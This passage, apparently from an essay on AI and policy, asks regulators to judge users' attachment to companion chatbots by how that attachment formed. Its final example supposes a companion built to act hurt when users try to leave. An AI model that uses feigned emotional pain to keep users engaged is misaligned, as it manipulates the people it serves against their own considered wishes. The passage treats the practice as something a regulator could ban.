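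A third reply is to judge a preference by how it formed rather than by its object. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Most would accept coming to like something by learning about it, but not through manipulation or an induced addiction. On this view, officials need to find out whether a company created users' attachment to a chatbot by means those users would reject if they understood them, but don't need to decide whether loving a chatbot is good for anyone.

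That test is hard to apply. Stockholm's residents often didn't know that their views had changed, or why, so a strict version would also count against their support for the charge. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak wish to be a different person shouldn't automatically override a strong desire. The test works best when the company's method is on record. If a company's documents show that it made a companion act hurt when users tried to leave, a regulator could ban the method, and users who learned about it and still wanted the companion could keep it.
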